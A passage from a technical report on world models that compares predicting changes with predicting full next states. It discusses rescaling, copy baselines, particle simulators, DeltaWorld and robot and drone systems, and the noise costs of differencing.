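The two studies partly agree. In both, the loss on visible patches made classification worse, and most of the damage disappeared when the predictor also received earlier encoder layers. This is probably because the predictor could then get local detail from those layers, so the final layer did not have to carry all of it.

Their results differ on outlining objects, possibly because Lowe and colleagues' original model already predicted four layers of the target encoder, including the first, which is close to the pixels. Its latents may already have contained the local detail that V-JEPA 2 lacked, so the new loss had little to add.

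Distance weighting may also work differently in the two models. Lowe and colleagues also used it and introduced the loss gradually, so leaving out these steps cannot explain the disagreement. But the average weight depends on the shape of the mask. If nearly every visible patch is close to a hidden one, the weights stay close to λ and the loss is strong. It is unclear whether a stronger loss would do harm. When Mur-Labadia and colleagues applied a constant weight from the start, outlines were best at λ = 0.2, but when they introduced it gradually, λ = 0.5 did better than 0.2 (32.2 versus 30.5). The studies also differ in model size and in whether the training data include video. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the benefit depends on V-JEPA's video training, but no experiment has separated these causes.

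The learned target can also cause trouble, because both models can change the latents they are supposed to reproduce. For example, when Wei and colleagues continued training V-JEPA 2.1 on recordings of people, local detail in the latents deteriorated, but the training loss did not reflect this. They solved most of the problem by taking the targets for visible patches from a frozen copy of the original model. The score for outlining body parts and clothing then fell only from 0.748 to 0.739.

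## Predicting the change instead of the next state

Masks and longer horizons make copying less accurate. With a change target, the network can still see the present state, but engineers subtract that state from what it has to predict. If x(t) is the present state, the target is

d(t) = x(t+1) − x(t),

and adding the predicted change to x(t) gives the next state. Papers often call this a delta, increment or residual target.

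On the oscillator at 0.1 radian per sample, copying the last position had an R² of 0.99. When the target is the change in position, copying means predicting zero. The error of that prediction equals the variance of the target, so its R² is 0. Whenever the average change is zero, R² on a change target equals the skill score, because both divide the model's error by the copy predictor's error.

### Why the scale matters

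Subtracting the present state does less for training than it does for the score. Let r̂ be the network's output. Engineers can compare r̂ with the change, or they can add x(t) to r̂ inside the network and compare the sum with the next state. The squared error is the same:

‖r̂ − (x(t+1) − x(t))‖² = ‖(x(t) + r̂) − x(t+1)‖².

The gradients are therefore the same too. Adding the present state to the network's output gives training a better starting point, because a network whose outputs start near zero begins by copying the present state and does not have to learn to do so. The human-motion network that Martinez and colleagues built in 2017 worked this way. But the loss still gives each part of the state the same weight as before.

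Rescaling changes those weights. Engineers divide each component of the change by its typical size σᵢ, usually its standard deviation in the training data, and train on

L = Σᵢ E[(r̂ᵢ − dᵢ/σᵢ)²].

Suppose the state contains two oscillators of equal variance, one advancing 0.1 radian per sample and the other 0.5. If a model predicts no change, its mean squared error is 1% of the first oscillator's variance and 24% of the second's. The slower oscillator therefore accounts for only 4% of the loss, compared with half when the changes are rescaled to equal variance.

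If every component has the same σ, rescaling only multiplies the loss by a constant. It then doesn't change how long a linear predictor that starts from zero takes to train with plain gradient descent, because the weights it has to learn grow by the same factor as the gradients. The constant can still matter when the prediction loss is combined with other losses.

Rescaling can also amplify noise. In a patch of video showing a bare table, the only change may be camera noise. The patch's σ is then tiny, and dividing by it makes the noise count as much as the motion of the robot's gripper. Setting a minimum value for σ avoids this.

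### What the network can still copy

Predicting the change removes only the simplest form of copying. If the network receives two positions, it can compute the last change and repeat it. If it receives three, it can also compute the last acceleration, a(t−1) = d(t−1) − d(t−2), and repeat that. The table gives the R² of each rule on the oscillator for three possible targets.

| Visible positions | Rule | Position | Change | Acceleration |
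|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy the position | 0.99 | 0 | −99 |
| 2 | Repeat the last change | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 3 | Repeat the last acceleration | 0.999999 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

Each extra position in the input lets a model copy one more order of difference. If engineers switch to a change target but leave two positions in the input, the model can reach the same 0.99 as before by copying the last change instead of the last position. When the sampling is this fine, a long enough input makes any order of difference copyable. The useful baseline for a change target is therefore the last visible change, and for an acceleration target the last visible acceleration.

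The target must also be the change from the last visible state to a later one. The backward change x(t) − x(t−1) is a difference between two inputs, even if a data file lists it as the velocity at time t. In the four-frame example at the start, every term in the loss was a change, but three of the four were visible. Delta-JEPA can safely use a difference between two known latents because that difference is an input to its action decoder, not a target.

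### Rescaling the inputs

Differencing the target does not speed up learning much either. In the linear predictor of the oscillator, gradient descent learned the weight on the level about 400 times faster than the weight on the velocity. That ratio depends only on the inputs, so neither differencing nor rescaling the target changes it. With a differenced target, the predictor starts from a copy instead of from zero, so it needs about 92,000 steps instead of 108,000 to match the rule that extends the last velocity.

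The remedy is to supply the last change as a separate input, divided by its standard deviation. The position and the rescaled change then have equal variance and a correlation of only 0.05. If each training step again removes about 1% of the remaining error, fewer than 500 steps leave less than 0.01% of the target's variance unexplained, compared with 1% when the prediction simply repeats the last change.

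This calculation assumes a linear predictor and exact measurements. In PokeWorld, Tan and colleagues gave their models the differences between images, which improved the velocity readout less than longer horizons did.

### Accelerations in particle simulators

*Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (2020) describes an early system that scaled every input and target to a mean of zero and a variance of one. The system represents a material as particles and predicts the acceleration of each one.

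Accelerations suit physical systems because forces often depend on where things are. For the oscillator,

a(t) = −2(1 − cos θ)·x(t),

so the target is proportional to the visible position, which is mostly the direction that gradient descent learns fastest. Even with two unscaled positions as input, the linear predictor explains 99.7% of the acceleration's variance after 460 steps. With the position as the target, it needed more than 100,000 steps to do better than extending the last velocity. The missing 0.3% still matters in a rollout, where it makes the swing about 17% larger with every cycle.

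The designers of the particle simulator dealt with such errors by adding noise during training, as Liu and colleagues later did for planets. They added small random errors to the input velocities, shifted the input positions to match, and subtracted the latest velocity error from the target. If the true velocity is v and the network receives v + ε, its target is a − ε, because

(v + ε) + (a − ε) = v + a.

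The network thus learns to cancel the velocity error in one step. The accumulated position error remains but stops growing.

*Learning rigid-body simulators over implicit shapes for large-scale scenes and vision* (2024) uses a similar method for solid objects. The network receives each point's last two velocities, computed from its last three positions, and predicts its acceleration. It can compute the previous acceleration by subtracting one velocity from the other. Because gravity is constant, repeating that value is correct for a falling object until it hits the ground. A test on such data should therefore score collisions separately.

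### Changes between latents

Several systems from 2026 predict changes in latents, mostly because so much of a video frame stays the same. Kerssies, Berton and colleagues (2026), in *A Frame is Worth One Token*, built a world model called DeltaWorld on the latents of DINOv3, an existing image encoder that they kept frozen. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder compares the latents of two consecutive frames and compresses the change into a single vector, the delta token. A frame of 512 by 512 pixels otherwise needs 1,024 vectors.
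2. A predictor receives the past delta tokens and predicts the next one.
3. A decoder combines the previous frame's latents with the predicted token to produce the next frame's latents.

The delta token is a learned description of the change, not the result of a subtraction. The first token in each video describes the change from a black frame, so it has to encode the whole scene.

The predictor generates many possible futures from random inputs, and training adjusts only the one closest to the truth. The table compares this design with simpler ones when predicting about 0.6 seconds ahead. The scores measure how well the outlines of objects in the predicted frame overlap with the true ones, on varied videos (VSPW) and driving videos (Cityscapes). "Average" is the score after averaging 20 predictions, and "best" is the score of the best one.

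| What the model predicts | VSPW, average | VSPW, best | Cityscapes, average | Cityscapes, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All latents, one future | 44.8 | – | 45.4 | – |
| All latents, many futures | 39.4 | 47.0 | 31.1 | 46.8 |
| Whole frame in one token | 40.3 | 45.7 | 35.5 | 42.7 |
| Change in one token | 44.4 | 46.8 | 45.5 | 48.7 |

Predicting the change was clearly better than predicting the whole frame in one token. Kerssies and colleagues attribute the higher average score to the previous frame being preserved when the model predicts no change. But a single token has limited capacity for an entire scene, whereas the decoder for changes also receives the previous frame, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of predicting changes from the benefit of having enough capacity. Predicting the change scored about the same on average as the model that predicts all latents and a single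 future.

The main DeltaWorld experiment includes a copy predictor and a perfect predictor, which uses the true future frame. At the same horizon, DeltaWorld's average prediction closed 17% of the gap between the two on VSPW, 38% on Cityscapes and 33% on depth estimation. A model that predicted all latents closed 26%, 33% and 38% on the same tests. DeltaWorld's advantage is that its predictions are varied and take little compute, which let the best of 20 predictions beat the other model on every test. Cosmos-4B, a much larger video model, scored slightly below copying on VSPW at 0.2 seconds, although part of its error may come from generating images that the researchers then had to encode again.

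A different system, also called *DeltaWorld* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026), provides a more direct test. This robot simulator predicts the exact difference zₜ₊₁ − zₜ between consecutive latents and adds it to the current latent. Hou, Cao and colleagues also give extra weight to places where the robot touches something. To find them, they remove the arm and the object from the image, encode it again, and check where the latents differ.

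Averaged over two benchmarks, the complete model had a Fréchet Video Distance of 191.5 (lower is better). This rose to 228.0 when the model predicted the whole next latent and to 207.6 without the extra weight on contacts. Squared pixel error rose from 0.0042 to 0.0063 and 0.0052, respectively. Since the loss formula does not rescale the differences, adding the current latent inside the network would have given exactly the same loss. The benefit therefore probably came from starting as a copy predictor rather than from a different training objective.

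Both systems freeze the encoder while they learn to predict. If the encoder were still learning, predicting the change would not prevent the slow-feature shortcut.

### An aerial navigator, a robot arm and a humanoid

*Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted changes to steer a drone towards the place shown in a photograph. The world model predicts what the drone would see after each of several candidate flights, and the drone follows the flight whose predicted final view best matches the photograph. The table gives the average distance between the chosen path and the true one.

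| Version | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the change | 1.256 | 1.174 | 1.091 |
| Predict the full next state | 1.370 | 1.309 | 1.263 |

With 32 candidates, picking at random gives an error of 1.80 and always picking the best one gives 0.63. Predicting changes therefore achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 46% for full states. Compression cannot explain this difference, because the model uses 32 vectors for a state and 32 for a change.

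The network predicts a change, but the loss compares the resulting full state with the true one. As this report uses the term, the target is therefore the full state, not the change. The version that predicts changes also has a decoder pretrained on real pairs of frames, which may account for some of the gain.

Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaWAM*, tested whether predicted changes are useful for choosing actions. They further trained Kerssies and colleagues' DeltaWorld on robot recordings with written instructions and passed its predictions to a policy. On LIBERO, the policy succeeded in 92.8% of trials when it received the current frame and the predicted delta tokens. Success fell to 79.0% when the researchers converted the same predictions back into full latents, and was 73.9% when the policy received only the current frame.

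The first two cases use the same world model, so the gap shows that the policy could use changes more easily than full states. It doesn't show which is the better training target. The policy with full latents also had to process about seven times as many vectors. The robot often failed by placing objects off-centre, and Jiang and colleagues think the compact delta tokens may lose the fine spatial detail needed to place them accurately. Several larger models reached 95% or more on the same benchmark.

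In *DiffGR00T*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a world model, without images, to predict how a humanoid robot's position, orientation, joint angles and velocities change over 20 milliseconds. They chose to predict changes because the robot's location would dominate the target if the model predicted the absolute state, and because the changes are small and have similar statistics throughout a movement.

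The model first updates the velocities and uses them to advance the positions and angles, then adds small learned corrections. It expresses the robot's overall movement relative to the direction the robot is facing, so a step forward is represented the same way anywhere in the room. The loss scales each type of quantity separately so that neither errors in metres nor errors in radians dominate. Wu and colleagues did not compare this model with one that predicts absolute states, so their results do not show how much the choice of target helped.

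### Carrying old content forward

Subtracting the current frame from the next removes only what stays in exactly the same place. If a white square moves ten pixels across a black background, the difference image contains a dark square at the old position and a bright one at the new position. A network trained to predict that difference has to produce both squares, although a single displacement describes the motion.

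The inertial video model of Gao and colleagues avoids this by moving stored content before it predicts anything new. It has two kinds of memory. One is a fixed grid that covers the scene, and the other is a set of regions that can move, each with its own content and coordinates. The model's learned gate g combines the moved content m̃ with newly predicted content m_new:

m = (1 − g)·m̃ + g·m_new.

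In one 64-frame example, g averaged about 0.02, so the model kept nearly everything it had carried forward. It wrote new content mainly where the robot touched a drawer and where the arm had just uncovered part of the scene.

The model's design makes copying the default, but the model still outputs a complete description of the next frame, and the loss covers all of it, including the copied part. Gao and colleagues trained four versions on robot videos and measured the error in content that was visible at the start and had since moved. The error was 0.514 without memory, 0.441 with an ordinary recurrent memory, 0.425 with the grid alone and 0.415 with the grid and the moving regions. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from having any memory at all. The full model's advantage over the one without memory was almost the same in a second pair of training runs, and smaller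 in a video game (0.568 compared with 0.608).

### The costs of differencing

Differencing amplifies measurement noise. If each measurement has an independent error with variance s², the difference between two has an error variance of 2s². An acceleration combines three measurements with weights 1, −2 and 1, so its error variance is 6s². The table shows the effect on the oscillator when the sensor's error is 5% of the position's standard deviation. All figures are percentages of the position's variance.

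| Target | Variance from motion | Variance from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 100% | 0.25% |
| Change | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Acceleration | 0.01% | 1.5% |

With an acceleration target, noise contributes 150 times as much variance as the spring does. The particle simulators can use such a target because they learn from exact simulated positions, and their designers know what noise they added.

Noise also makes part of the target redundant again, because x(t+1) − x(t) contains the error in x(t), which is already in the input. Suppose the network has learned the position of an object that never moves. If the latest measurement is too high, the next one will probably be lower, so the network can predict a downward change. It then gets an R² of 0.5 on the change target and a skill score of 0.5, even though nothing moves. For noisy data, an average of recent measurements is therefore a better baseline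 than the latest measurement alone.

Finer sampling makes the problem worse, because halving the time between samples cuts how much variance motion adds to the change to about a quarter, while the noise stays the same. At 0.05 radian per sample, noise adds twice as much variance to the change as motion does. Over a gap of 0.5 radian, the variance from motion equals 24% of the position's variance, and the variance from noise is still only 0.5%. Engineers can keep a high sampling rate and take the change over several samples, but the network then has to predict further ahead.

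Small errors also add up, because a rollout sums the predicted changes and keeps past errors unless the network learns to cancel them. If every predicted change in position is too large by b, the position is wrong by 100b after 100 steps. If the model predicts acceleration instead, the same constant error makes the position wrong by 5,050b. Independent random errors in the predicted change add up more slowly, to about ten times the typical one-step error after 100 steps. A model that predicts full states also feeds its errors back into its input, but it may learn to return to plausible states.

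Training on the model's own outputs reduces this problem. In Zhu and colleagues' drone experiments with 32 candidates, training on eight-step rollouts instead of single steps reduced the path error from 1.292 to 1.091. That improvement is slightly larger than the one from predicting changes instead of full states. Jiang and colleagues' policy did better with six predicted changes than with eight (92.8% compared with 90.0%), which they attribute to accumulating errors.

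The humanoid model ranked actions more accurately over a middle horizon than over a very short or long one. Wu and colleagues had it rank four possible action sequences and checked how often its first choice matched a physics simulator's. They matched 62.7% of the time after one step of 20 milliseconds, 76.8% after five, 70.4% after ten and 64.2% after twenty, compared with 25% for random guessing. One step is probably too short for the actions to make a clear difference, while over twenty steps the model's errors build up. In a separate test, the predicted position was off by 3 to 4 centimetres after ten steps, or 0.2 seconds, and the predicted joint velocities had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true ones. Wu and colleagues therefore gave most velocities no weight when they used the model to train the robot's policy.
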